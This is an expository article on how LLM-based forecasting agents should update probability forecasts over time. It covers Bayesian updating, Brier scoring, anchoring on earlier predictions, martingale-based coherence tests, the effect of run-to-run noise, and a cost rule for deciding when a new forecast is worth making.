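# How forecasting agents should update: when to forecast again and how to avoid anchoring on earlier predictions

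## What it means to revise a forecast

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% that states how likely a forecaster thinks an event is. Revising a forecast means replacing that number while the question is still open, usually because something relevant has happened. People have long done this for the weather, elections and markets. Language models with search tools now do it too, but their situation is unusual because whoever builds the system decides whether the model sees its earlier forecast word for word or starts with no trace of it. Either choice can make the new forecast worse, and forecasting again unnecessarily costs money.

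### One question and two pieces of news

On 1 May a forecaster estimates a 30% probability that a bill will pass by 30 June. On 12 May a committee approves the bill. On 3 June the leadership postpones the floor vote by two weeks.

Bayes' rule tells the forecaster how far to move. The probability before the news is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. Between them stands the likelihood ratio: how probable the news is if the bill is going to pass, divided by how probable it is if the bill is going to fail. Suppose that 90% of comparable bills that pass on time have cleared committee by mid-May, against 30% of those that fail. The ratio is then 3. The rule is simplest in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its opposite:

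$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

A prior of 30% is odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Tripling those odds gives 1.29, which is a probability of 1.29/2.29, or about 56%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds start at −0.85 and the committee vote adds ln 3 = 1.10, giving 0.25, which again corresponds to 56%. A forecaster who moved only to 40% after the vote would have underreacted, and one who jumped to 80% would have overreacted. If postponement happens to 20% of the bills that pass and 40% of those that fail, its likelihood ratio is one half, so it adds −0.69 to the log odds and lowers the forecast to 39%.

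The size of a revision in percentage points is a poor guide to whether it was right. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a 30% forecast by 26 points but a 90% forecast by only 6. Before the news arrives, the forecaster should expect no change on average, since possible rises and falls balance once each is weighted by its probability. *Update Yourself Incrementally*, an essay on everyday Bayesian reasoning from Read the Sequences, recommends lowering confidence slightly after mildly contrary evidence, even when the favoured view is correct.

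Estimating the likelihood ratio is harder than doing the arithmetic. Nobody has a table of similar bills to calculate it from, so in practice the 90% and the 30% are judgements. Language models also estimate these ratios poorly. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, asked a model directly for the logarithm of the ratio and got inflated weights, often with the wrong sign. It worked better to ask, in separate calls, how typical the search results would look if the event were going to happen and if it were not.

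### Counting the same evidence twice

On 13 May a second newspaper reports the committee's approval. If the forecaster applies the ratio of 3 again, the forecast goes from 56% to 79%, even though nothing new has happened. The correct ratio for the second report is about 1, because once the forecaster knows of the vote, another article about it is roughly as likely whether the bill will pass or fail. Each likelihood ratio has to be conditional on the evidence already counted. Partial overlap is more common than exact repetition. For example, a columnist may think the bill will pass because of both the committee vote and her own count of supporters, but only her count is new evidence.

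Murphy's version of the update has a term for this problem:

$$\operatorname{logit} b_T = \operatorname{logit} b_0 + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t$$

Here logit means log odds, $b_0$ is the prior, $b_T$ is the belief after $T$ searches, and $\lambda_t$ is the log likelihood ratio for the results of search $t$. A factor $\alpha$ below 1 reduces the weight of every piece of evidence. If the evidence is two copies of one report, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the right answer, but it also halves the weight of any independent evidence. In Murphy's trials on 80 questions, the most accurate variant used $\alpha = 0.35$. That value was chosen on the same questions used to measure accuracy, and the model's typicality ratings are only proxies for likelihoods, so it probably reflects bad ratings as well as overlapping evidence.

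### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the bill passes, the forecast of 56% scores (0.56 − 1)² = 0.19 and the later forecast of 39% scores 0.37. The revision to 39% followed the evidence correctly but still made the score worse, so a single outcome is weak evidence of an update's quality.

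The meteorologist Glenn Brier devised the score for weather forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about forecasters who play the system by reporting something other than what they think. Modern terminology calls a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse, the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes $q$ and reports $p$, the expected score is

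$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and only $p = q$ makes the first term vanish. At a belief of 56%, honesty costs 0.25 on average and a report of 100% costs 0.44.

Absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. If a forecaster believes an event is 56% likely, reporting 56% gives an expected error of 0.49, while reporting 100% gives 0.44. A forecaster minimizing expected error would therefore jump between 0% and 100% whenever its belief crossed 50%. The Brier score removes this incentive. It also contains no term for the previous forecast, so the forecaster gains nothing by looking consistent.

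Several variants are in use, and their numbers are easy to confuse:

| Score | Perfect | Worst | 50% on a yes/no question | 56%, and the bill passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, one probability | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Brier's original, summed over all outcomes | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Brier Index | 100% | 0% | 50% | 56% |
| Brier skill score, as in *FutureSim* | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

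Brier's original score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so on a yes/no question it is twice the modern score. In his worked example, ten forecasts of rain score 0.19, while forecasting the correct long-run frequency of 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

The Brier Index, a newer measure, is one minus the square root of the mean Brier score, expressed as a percentage. A mean Brier score of 0.086 becomes 70.6%. This is different from the share of questions a forecaster gets right. Someone who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is on the right side every time but has an index of 51%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, who define the index for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, first claimed that it was strictly proper but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected.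 On a single question, the index reduces to absolute error and has the fault described above. The distortion is already small with ten independent questions and shrinks further as their number grows.

The Brier skill score in the last row suits questions for which the forecaster has to think up the possible answers. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, use it in a replay environment, a test that releases dated news day by day so that agents can forecast events whose outcomes the testers already know. The score is

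$$1 - \sum_{o}\left(p(o) - \mathbf{1}[o \text{ is true}]\right)^2$$

summed over the answers the agent names and the true one. Naming nothing scores 0. For the winner of the 2026 Super Bowl, an agent that gave the Seattle Seahawks 55%, the Chiefs 25% and the 49ers 10% would have scored 0.725, since Seattle won. One that gave the Chiefs 55%, the Bills 20%, Seattle 15% and the 49ers 10% would have scored −0.075, worse than silence, even though the winner was on its list.

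Traditionally, a skill score measures improvement over a reference forecast, typically long-run frequencies, as a fraction of the greatest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper. The *FutureSim* score avoids this problem because its reference is abstention, which always has a squared error of exactly 1, so the ratio simplifies to 1 minus the agent's squared error. Goel and colleagues prove that this score is strictly proper for the answers an agent names.

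### The parts of a forecasting agent

*ForecastCompass* (2026) defines agentic forecasting as a task in which a language-model agent takes a question and a pool of evidence available at the time, and returns a reasoning record and a probability for each outcome. Most agents gather the evidence themselves. In Murphy's design, the model works in a loop of up to ten steps. At each step it reads the question and the history so far, then chooses an action, such as searching the web, reading a particular page or querying a data source. When it has enough evidence, it submits a probability. As it works, it keeps belief notes, a short structured summary of its current probability, its confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. The instructions, tools and memory around the model make up its harness.

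In one run, a model revised its estimate several times before submitting a single forecast. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. The model began at 50%, fell to 5% after a search turned up the poor record of attempts to rename places, and rose to 65% when it found the executive order and learned that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed at 65% through several inconclusive searches, then submitted 28%. Murphy attributes the final drop to the model connecting two facts it already had, both of which suggested that the site used static maps that are slow to change. The name did not appear in time. A forecaster can therefore have good reason to revise without new information, after thinking harder about the evidence it already has.

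Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. If the bill passed before the cutoff, the model may remember the result. Researchers who test agents on past questions therefore choose models with earlier cutoffs and hide later web pages from the search tool. Neither safeguard is fully reliable, and a leaked result would make a revision look skilful. Murphy cautions that a model may know facts from after its advertised cutoff. Goel and colleagues set a commercial search engine to return nothing after 30 January 2026, but it returned a page dated 9 January that listed the medallists of an Olympic race held in February.

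### Three ways to return to a question

By 4 June, the agent has a forecast on file from 12 May that puts the bill at 56%. Its designers can have it forecast from scratch, show it the old number, or show it the old belief notes.

A fresh forecast, made without seeing earlier ones, cannot carry over their mistakes. Its weakness is run-to-run noise, because the same agent can give different answers to the same question. Murphy's five runs on the WorldAtlas question had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and a mean of 57%, on the wrong side of the outcome. That spread was unusually wide; on questions from prediction markets, the average for two Gemini models was between about 3 and 10 points. Still, if a fresh forecast on a day with little news is 63% and the old one was 56%, the difference may be only noise. Averaging several runs reduces the noise but costs more. A full evaluation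 of Murphy's agent on 400 questions cost about $250, so repeating it daily for three months would cost over $20,000.

Seeing the previous forecast takes little effort and helps keep successive forecasts steady, but it can lead to anchoring, which means staying closer to an earlier estimate than the evidence warrants because that estimate came first. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the effect famous in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In their best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated an unrelated percentage. The median estimate was 45% among those who saw the wheel stop at 65 and 25% among those who saw it stop at 10.

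The agent also cannot tell what evidence went into a bare number. If the search on 4 June brings up both the committee vote and the postponement, and the agent applies both to 56%, it counts the vote twice and arrives at 66% instead of the correct 39%.

Old notes prevent that mistake if they list the evidence with dates, but they can also lead an agent to mistake an earlier guess for a fact. Suppose the May notes recorded that the majority leader supports the bill, based on one unsourced article. If the notes don't mention how weak that evidence was, the agent may read the claim in June and rely on it. Goel and colleagues saw agents treat their own earlier rationales and lessons as hard truths and then make overconfident errors. *FutureSim* gives agents both their earlier numbers, in a file with the current forecast on each question, and their notes, in a memory that persists from day to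 day. A forecast made with either or both in view is a carried forecast.

### Reliance that the evidence supports

A new forecast can reasonably stay close to an old one. An agent's old estimate, unlike the wheel of fortune, usually carries information about the answer, because it draws on searches that today's run may not repeat. Suppose that on 4 June the agent finds the news of the postponement but misses the committee vote. Starting from the original 30%, it would arrive at 18%. If it instead updates from the old 56%, which already reflects the vote, it reaches 39%, the answer that uses all the evidence. The agent is right to rely on the old number even though it cannot fully explain it. It would be anchoring if it had all the evidence in front of it and still answered 50% instead of 39% because it had seen the 56%.

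Murphy puts the market price into the agent's instructions and calls it an anchor, and accuracy on market questions improves substantially. This is justified reliance in the sense used here, since the price combines what many traders know. Goel and colleagues describe something similar with memory. When searches returned only weak or stale material, agents with their notes often kept a well-calibrated earlier view, while agents without notes tended to reason from scratch and move towards a plausible but poorly supported story.

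An old estimate deserves more weight the more information it reflects that the new search missed. An experimenter can therefore test for anchoring by holding the evidence fixed and changing only the old estimate. The agent's forecast should not change if it can see all the evidence behind that estimate. If some of that evidence is missing, a sensible forecaster would adjust the forecast somewhat when the old estimate changes, so the experimenter has to establish how much adjustment is too much.

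## Theory: how a coherent series of forecasts behaves

An experimenter who controls the evidence can test for anchoring directly. Someone studying a working agent usually has only its dated probability forecasts and the eventual outcomes, and does not know what the right forecast was on any given day. But probability theory still restricts how a coherent series of forecasts can behave, and economists and statisticians have turned those restrictions into tests.

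### Why changes average out to zero

In the bill example, the forecaster starts at 30% and should put the probability of committee approval at 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 48%, which counts both the bills that go on to pass and those that fail. Approval would raise the forecast to 56%. If the committee didn't approve the bill, the forecast would fall to 6%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 30%.

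This holds for any evidence. Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let $I_t$ be everything the forecaster knows on day $t$. A coherent forecast is the expected value of $Y$ given that knowledge, $p_t = E[Y \mid I_t]$. Then

$$E[p_{t+1} \mid I_t] = E\big[E[Y \mid I_{t+1}] \mid I_t\big] = E[Y \mid I_t] = p_t$$

The second equality is the law of iterated expectations. If the forecaster averages the forecasts it might make tomorrow over everything it might learn by then, the result is today's forecast. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. Successive changes in the forecast are therefore uncorrelated, so a rise yesterday is no reason to expect a rise today.

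The proof assumes that the forecaster retains what they have learned. A forecaster who forgets the committee vote between May and June violates this assumption, and so does an agent that bases its new forecast only on a new search that misses an article it found earlier. The proof also assumes that every forecast concerns the same event. Foster and Stine (2021) stress in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* that the martingale is a sequence of forecasts of a single future value. Daily forecasts of the next day's rain concern different events, so they need not form a martingale.

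### Movement and uncertainty

A forecaster who keeps changing its mind should be learning something, so its forecasts should end up closer to 0% or 100%. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, formalized this idea using movement and uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. Uncertainty is $u_t = p_t(1-p_t)$, which is 0.25 at a forecast of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

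The proof starts from one step. Expanding the squares gives

$$(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2 - (u_t - u_{t+1}) = (2p_t - 1)(p_t - p_{t+1})$$

The left side is the excess movement for that step. On the right, the first factor is known on day $t$ and the second averages zero because the series is a martingale, so the product averages zero. Summing over the steps gives the same result for the whole series. If the series ends with the outcome, the final uncertainty is zero, so expected total movement is $p_0(1-p_0)$.

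Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the probability of getting two heads in two coin tosses, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the forecast goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

The starting forecast therefore fixes the expected sum of the squared changes, and the news determines whether that sum comes from many small updates or a few large ones. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Kwa considers a forecast that starts at 50% and moves up or down one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. Each step adds 0.0001 to the sum, which has an expected value of 0.25, so the forecast takes 2,500 steps on average, compared with 25 if each step were ten points.

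Movement must be measured with squared changes because a coherent forecaster taking tiny steps could cover any total distance, so no sum of plain distances would be evidence of incoherence. With squares, even a single series can move too much to be credible. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent series starting at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.07, which is about 52 swings of 20 points. There is no similar test for too little movement in a single series, since a coherent series can easily reach its outcome with almost none.

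An observer can check a series of forecasts before the outcome is known. Foster and Stine show that movement so far plus present uncertainty is a martingale, so on average it should stay at its starting value. If an agent began at 50%, has accumulated 0.40 of movement and now stands at 60%, its present uncertainty is 0.24 and its total is 0.64, where 0.25 was expected. The forecasts should still form a martingale when there are gaps between them. If an agent forecasts only on Mondays, each change should reflect a week's news.

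The equality also holds for questions with several possible answers, once movement and uncertainty are summed over the answers, but not for a single-number estimate of a quantity. An estimate of a company's profit can swing back and forth for months and still be coherent if the range of possible profits is wide enough, so the tester also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was.

### One forecast followed to its outcome

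Suppose a forecast starts at 50%. Before the question resolves, news arrives that is equally likely to justify a forecast of 70% or 30%. The table compares three forecasters who receive the same news. One moves half as far as it should, one moves the full distance, and one moves one and a half times that distance.

| Size of the move | Revised forecast | Movement at the news | Expected movement at the outcome | Total | Excess movement |
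|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 60% or 40% | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| Full | 70% or 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0 |
| One and a half | 80% or 20% | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 | +0.06 |

When the news is good, the first forecaster's forecast is 60% but the event happens 70% of the time, so the last step contributes 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22. The total is 0.23, which is 0.02 below the budget of 0.25.

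The movement at the outcome is also the expected Brier score of the revised forecast. The half-mover and the overshooter both score 0.22, so a reader can tell which of them underreacted from the sign of the excess movement but not from their accuracy.

Before the outcome arrives, however, all three records pass the test exactly. The half-mover's movement of 0.01 equals the fall in its uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.24, and the two quantities are also equal for the other two forecasters. One reason is that they all start at 50%, where the factor $2p_t-1$ is zero and the test cannot detect anything. The more fundamental reason is that a coherent forecaster would also move to 60% or 40% if the news were weaker. Here, only the outcomes reveal that events forecast at 60% are happening 70% of the time. If more news had come first, a later forecast that corrected the mistake would also have revealed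 it. Without such a correction, the mistake stays hidden until the question resolves.

The general formula for the score in this example is $0.08k(k-1)$, where $k$ is the size of the move as a multiple of the correct one. Underreacting can lower the score only to −0.02, while moving twice as far as is correct raises it to +0.16. A forecaster who ignores the news scores exactly zero, the same as one who updates correctly. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test does not detect ignored evidence, and consider this defensible when the forecaster could reasonably have missed the evidence. This gap is serious for an agent whose main job is to search for evidence, because an agent that answers 50% to every question and never revises would pass.

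A positive result also has more than one possible cause. The forecaster may give the news too much weight, or may give what it knew before too little. In log odds, the two faults are

$$\operatorname{logit} p_{t+1} = a \operatorname{logit} p_t + c\,\lambda_{t+1}$$

where $\lambda_{t+1}$ is the log likelihood ratio of the news and a Bayesian has $a = c = 1$. Augenblick and Rabin simulated twenty rounds of signals, each correct 75% of the time. Raising $c$ to 1.25 produced 27% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Lowering $a$ to 0.75 produced 144% more, and even $a = 0.95$, a small loss of old knowledge at each step, produced 14% more. An agent that reacts sensibly to today's articles but loses track of last month's could therefore show large excess movement.

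In the extreme case, $a = 0$, the forecaster uses only the latest signal. It would still be calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 75% chance happen 75% of the time, but its forecasts would swing back and forth for as long as the signals continued.

Forecasters who overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news can show roughly the right total movement, because the two errors offset each other. To separate the errors, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, group forecasts by time to resolution and regress average movement on the average fall in uncertainty. For a coherent forecaster, the regression line has an intercept of zero and a slope of 1. A positive intercept and a slope below 1 indicate overreaction when there is little to learn and underreaction when there is a lot.

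All of these results concern averages, so the tests need many questions. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to rely on the usual significance test only when the total movement across the data is at least 3. That takes about 12 resolved questions that start at 50%, or 34 that start at 10%.

### The slope test

Another test uses an ordinary regression. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, take many pairs of earlier and later forecasts and fit a straight line to the change as a function of the earlier forecast:

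$$p_{\text{later}} - p_{\text{earlier}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, p_{\text{earlier}} + e$$

The least-squares slope is the covariance of the change with the earlier forecast, divided by the variance of the earlier forecast. It should be zero for a coherent forecaster, because the earlier forecast cannot predict the direction of the change. A positive slope means high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. A negative slope means forecasts tend to return towards the middle, as they do after overreaction.

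In the worked example, events the half-mover forecasts at 60% happen 70% of the time, and those it forecasts at 40% happen 30% of the time, so its slope is +1. The overshooter's slope is −1/3. When changes average zero overall, excess movement for a step equals $-2\beta_1$ times the variance of the earlier forecasts, so the two tests measure the same thing on different scales.

The regression and the movement test can disagree when forecasts drift in one direction on average. Suppose that an agent's 70% forecasts fall to 60% on average and its 90% forecasts fall to 80%. These falls are completely predictable, but because they are the same size, the regression puts them into the intercept $\beta_0$ and gives a slope of zero. The movement test gives an excess of 0.06. If the forecasts had been 30% and 70% and both had risen by ten points, the slope and the excess would both have been zero,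 and the tester would have had to look at the average change to find the drift.

Neither test uses what happened before the earlier forecast. Suppose half of an agent's 60% forecasts have just risen from 50% and are about to return there, while the other half have just dropped from 70% and are about to return there. The average change from 60% is zero, although anyone with the full record could predict every move. Foster and Stine regress each change on several earlier forecasts, which would detect this pattern.

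Augenblick and Rabin's test was much better at detecting steady misweighting of news than a test of whether each change in a forecast predicts the next. Given 100 simulated series from a forecaster who gave news 85% of its proper weight, their test detected the fault 63% of the time, compared with 14% for the other test. They accept that tests of successive changes may work better on overreactions that the forecaster soon reverses.

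A positive slope also doesn't show which of the two forecasts was wrong. He and colleagues compare the belief a language model expresses at the start of its answer with the one it expresses after reasoning. If the evidence warrants 70%, the slope is positive both when the model moves from 60% to 70%, where reasoning has helped, and when it moves from 70% to 80%, where reasoning has done harm. We need outcomes to tell the two cases apart.

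### How noise imitates overreaction

Both tests assume that the recorded number is the forecaster's considered view, but a language model's forecast also contains run-to-run noise. If the recorded forecast is $\hat p_t = p_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $p_t$ is coherent and $\varepsilon_t$ is an independent error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then each recorded change contains two errors, which add $2\sigma^2$ to its expected square. Noise also lowers measured uncertainty by $\sigma^2$ on average, but it does so for both forecasts, so the expected fall in uncertainty is unchanged. Expected excess movement is therefore $2\sigma^2$ per step instead of zero.

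The slope suffers as well. An error that makes today's forecast too high makes the next change too low, since tomorrow's run will probably not repeat it. For a coherent forecaster the estimated slope tends to

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{\operatorname{Var}(p_t)+\sigma^2}$$

which is always negative. A rational but noisy forecaster thus appears to overreact on both tests.

The size of the effect depends on how often the agent forecasts. Murphy's average spreads on market questions ranged from about 3 to 10 points. A spread of 5 points adds 0.005 of excess movement per step, or 0.30 over 60 daily forecasts. The expected movement for a question starting at 50% is 0.25 in total, so the agent would show more than twice that even if it weighed every article perfectly. Its slope would depend on the choice of questions. The slope would be about −0.04 if the agent's true forecasts had a standard deviation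 of 25 points, and −0.20 if they had one of 10.

Augenblick and Rabin derived how noise affects movement and judged the effect small for reasonable amounts of noise. In their simulation, noise with a spread of about 5 points raised movement by only 8%. But their simulated signals were strong enough to push the forecasts close to 0% or 100% within a few rounds, where there is little room for noise. Noise has much more room to add movement when a forecast stays near 50% for two months.

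The arithmetic above applies to fresh forecasts, whose errors are independent. If the agent instead carries its forecast forward, starting from yesterday's number and adding a new random error each day without correcting the old ones, the new errors can average zero at every step and the series can pass both tests while the question is open. The accumulated error then appears as excess movement only when the question resolves. A low score on an unresolved series can therefore mean that the agent is keeping its old errors.

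Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, correct both tests. For the slope, they use the forecast from one step further back:

$$\tilde\beta_1 = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p_{t+1}-p_t,\; p_{t-1})}{\operatorname{Cov}(p_t,\; p_{t-1})}$$

The error in $p_{t-1}$ does not occur in the change from $t$ to $t+1$, so the bias disappears. For movement, two consecutive changes share one error with opposite signs, so their product averages $-\sigma^2$. The correction subtracts twice the size of that product. In 300 simulated runs of an ideal Bayesian with noise added, the corrections moved the slope from −0.035 to +0.002 and excess movement from +0.024 to −0.001.

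The movement correction treats every tendency of consecutive changes to reverse as noise. If an agent overreacts to a headline and moves back the next day, the correction therefore removes part of the overreaction it is supposed to measure. Running the agent several times on identical information avoids this problem by measuring $\sigma^2$ directly, but it requires extra runs.

Noise can only lower the slope, so it cannot explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues report for language models, and it may have made them look smaller than they are. Noise could, however, produce negative slopes, so those that Akke and colleagues report in a different setting had to be corrected for it before anyone could interpret them.

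Augenblick and Rabin question whether testers should remove noise when it reflects real changes in what the forecaster believes. But people use the number an agent publishes, and noise adds $\sigma^2$ to that number's expected Brier score. Measuring noise separately is useful because averaging several runs reduces noise but does not correct an agent that consistently gives headlines too much weight.

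### Drift towards a deadline

A forecast that slides steadily in one direction doesn't prove slow updating, though people often think it does because a forecaster who could predict the next move should have made it already. A martingale requires the average change to be zero, but rises and falls don't have to be equally likely.

Consider a question on whether a volcano will erupt within 100 days, where the chance is the same every day and the forecast starts at 40%. The chance of 100 quiet days is 60%, so the chance of an eruption on any one day is $1 - 0.6^{1/100}$, or about 0.51%. After $d$ days without an eruption, the correct forecast is

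$$p_d = 1 - 0.6^{(100-d)/100}$$

This gives 32% after 25 quiet days, 23% after 50, 12% after 75 and 5% after 90. On the first day, the forecast has a 99.49% chance of falling by 0.31 points and a 0.51% chance of jumping by 60 points to certainty. Weighted by probability, the fall and the jump are each 0.31 points, so the expected change is zero. Over the first 50 days, the forecaster has a 77% chance of recording only small declines.

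Quiet days are evidence, so Bayes' rule applies to them. If no eruption is coming before the deadline, the first 50 days are certain to be quiet. If one is coming, the chance that it happens in the second half of the period is 44%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.44, which lowers the forecast from 40% to 23%. An agent that still forecasts 40% on day 50 because its search found no news has underreacted, even though its record looks steadier.

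Lawrence, a commenter on Kwa's post, used a similar example to dispute the idea that frequent one-point updates are the norm. He imagined a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years and zero afterwards. In a typical week the forecast falls by about a tenth of a point, and the expected number of weeks with a change above one point is 0.5, because such a change happens only if the catastrophe does. Kwa and Lawrence later agreed that both patterns are coherent and that which one occurs depends on how the evidence arrives.

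Forecasts can also drift upward. Augenblick and Rabin describe a candidate who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day, so each day without one raises his chances. Drift can also occur without a deadline. Suppose a forecast stands at 80% and the next signal has a 75% chance of being right, whether or not the event will happen. The signal has a 65% chance of being favourable, which would raise the forecast to 92%, and a 35% chance of being unfavourable, which would lower it to 57%. The forecast is more likely to rise than fall, but the average change is still zero because the possible fall is larger.

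How much a forecast should drift depends on when the event could happen. If a legislature will vote on a fixed date, quiet days before the vote provide no information about the result, so the forecast should not fall just because time has passed.

A single quiet series from the volcano question produces only about 0.002 of movement against an expected 0.24, so it looks like severe underreaction. The rest of the movement comes from the 40% of questions on which the volcano erupts and the forecast jumps to 100%. A tester who examines only questions that are still open leaves out those jumps and will find a downward drift even in perfect forecasts. A fair test averages the changes over every question in the original set, including those that have resolved. If eruptions happen less often than the forecasts implied, that average will be negative, which is evidence that the forecasts started too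 high or came down too slowly.

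## Theory: when to forecast again and how much of the old estimate to keep

Whether a new forecast is worth making depends on how much it is likely to improve on the old one. Tests of coherence cannot show this, because a forecaster who updates once a month can be as coherent as one who updates every hour. Squared changes in the forecast also measure the improvement.

### What an update is worth

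Let $p$ be the forecast on file and $q$ the forecast that a calibrated forecaster would make today after doing the research. If today's evidence warrants $q$, keeping $p$ has an expected Brier score of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, by the same algebra that showed the score to be proper. Reporting $q$ scores $q(1-q)$, so the gain from updating is $(q-p)^2$. Nobody knows $q$ before doing the research, so the forecaster has to average over the values it might take:

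$$\text{expected gain} = E\big[(q-p)^2\big] = D$$

If news is equally likely to move a 50% forecast to 70% or 30%, $D$ is 0.04 and the expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.21. The square root of $D$ is the typical size of the move, here 20 points. News that typically moves the forecast by 2 points lowers the expected score by only 0.0004, a hundredth as much.

The proof requires only that the new forecast be calibrated, so the old one can be arbitrarily bad. $D$ therefore includes both corrections of old mistakes and responses to news. But if the new forecaster overreacts, the squared change overstates the gain. The forecaster who overshot by moving from 50% to 80% or 20% on the same news had a squared change of 0.09 but improved its score by only 0.03.

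Suppose that each unit of Brier score costs the forecast's users $S$ dollars a day, that the forecast will stand for $L$ more days, and that the research costs $c$. Forecasting again pays when

$$S \times L \times D > c$$

If $S$ is \$20 and $c$ is \$4, a forecast that will stand for 30 days is worth redoing when the typical move is above 8 points. For a forecast that will stand for only three days, the typical move has to be above 26 points. The \$4 is close to what *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports for one commercial model with notes.

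The rule assumes that losses grow with the square of the error, as they roughly do when people scale a hedge or a stock order to the probability. But someone who will act only if the probability exceeds 60% gains nothing when the forecast moves from 20% to 40%. If that person will decide on a known date, only the forecast in force on that date matters.

An agent can first estimate $D$ from the expected movement that remains, $p(1-p)$. If news arrives evenly over the $N$ days left, one day's news has an expected squared change of $p(1-p)/N$. With 50 days to go, that is 0.005 for a 50% forecast, or a typical daily move of 7 points. The typical move for a 5% forecast is about 3 points. If the agent plans no later forecast, the revised number will stand for all $N$ days, so $N$ cancels and a day's news is worth $S\,p(1-p)$ however near the deadline is. Closer to the deadline, a day's news moves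 the forecast further but is useful for less time. At the prices above, a day's news is worth \$5 for the 50% forecast and 95 cents for the 5% one, so the agent should rarely spend \$4 reopening a confident forecast without a specific reason.

News usually arrives unevenly. In one series that Foster and Stine simulated, the forecast hardly moved until after the 25th of 40 periods. They apply this to retailers, who often pay less if they order early. If forecasts barely move until a month before the season, a retailer who could order six months ahead gains little by waiting until one month ahead, and may as well take the lower price.

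### When the new forecast is noisier than the old one

A language model's forecast is $q$ plus a random error, which has variance $v_0$ in the old forecast and $v_1$ in the new one. The old forecast's expected squared error relative to $q$ is $D + v_0$, and the new one's is $v_1$. Replacing the old forecast improves the expected score only if $D + v_0 > v_1$.

This condition matters when designers spend more on the first forecast than on later ones. Suppose the forecast on file is the average of $K$ runs, each with noise variance $v$, and the update is a single run. Then $v_0 = v/K$ and $v_1 = v$, so replacement pays only when

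$$D > v\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Murphy measured average spreads of 9.4 points without belief notes and 3.0 points with them, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on market questions. If the old forecast is based on five runs and the spread is 9.4 points, the typical move must exceed about 8 points before a single new run improves on the old forecast. With a spread of 3.0 points, the threshold is about 3. Two new runs would lower the 8-point threshold to about 5, and five would remove it. These thresholds are slightly too low for a typical set of questions, because the square of the average spread is less than the average variance.

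### How much weight the new forecast deserves

The agent can do better than choosing between the two numbers. If it puts a weight $w$ on the new forecast and $1-w$ on the old one, and the errors are independent, the expected squared error is

$$(1-w)^2(D+v_0) + w^2 v_1$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

$$w = \frac{D+v_0}{D+v_0+v_1}$$

The new forecast gets more weight when a lot has probably changed or the old forecast was noisy, and less when the new forecast is noisy. The table shows the best weight for three cases, using Murphy's two spreads.

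| Typical move | Single old run, spread 9.4 | Average of five old runs, spread 9.4 | Single old run, spread 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 8 points | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 20 points | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Suppose the old forecast for the bill was 56% and a fresh run on a quiet day gives 63%. If news on such days typically moves the forecast by 2 points and both numbers are single runs with a spread of 9.4 points, the agent should publish about 60%. If the 56% was an average of five runs, it should publish about 57%.

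Blending always lowers the expected squared error, by $(D+v_0)^2/(D+v_0+v_1)$, so this reduction replaces $D$ in the cost rule. On the quiet day with two single runs, it is 0.0047. Averaging two runs would have produced 0.0044 of that even if nothing had happened, and the agent could have gotten that part on the first day by running twice.

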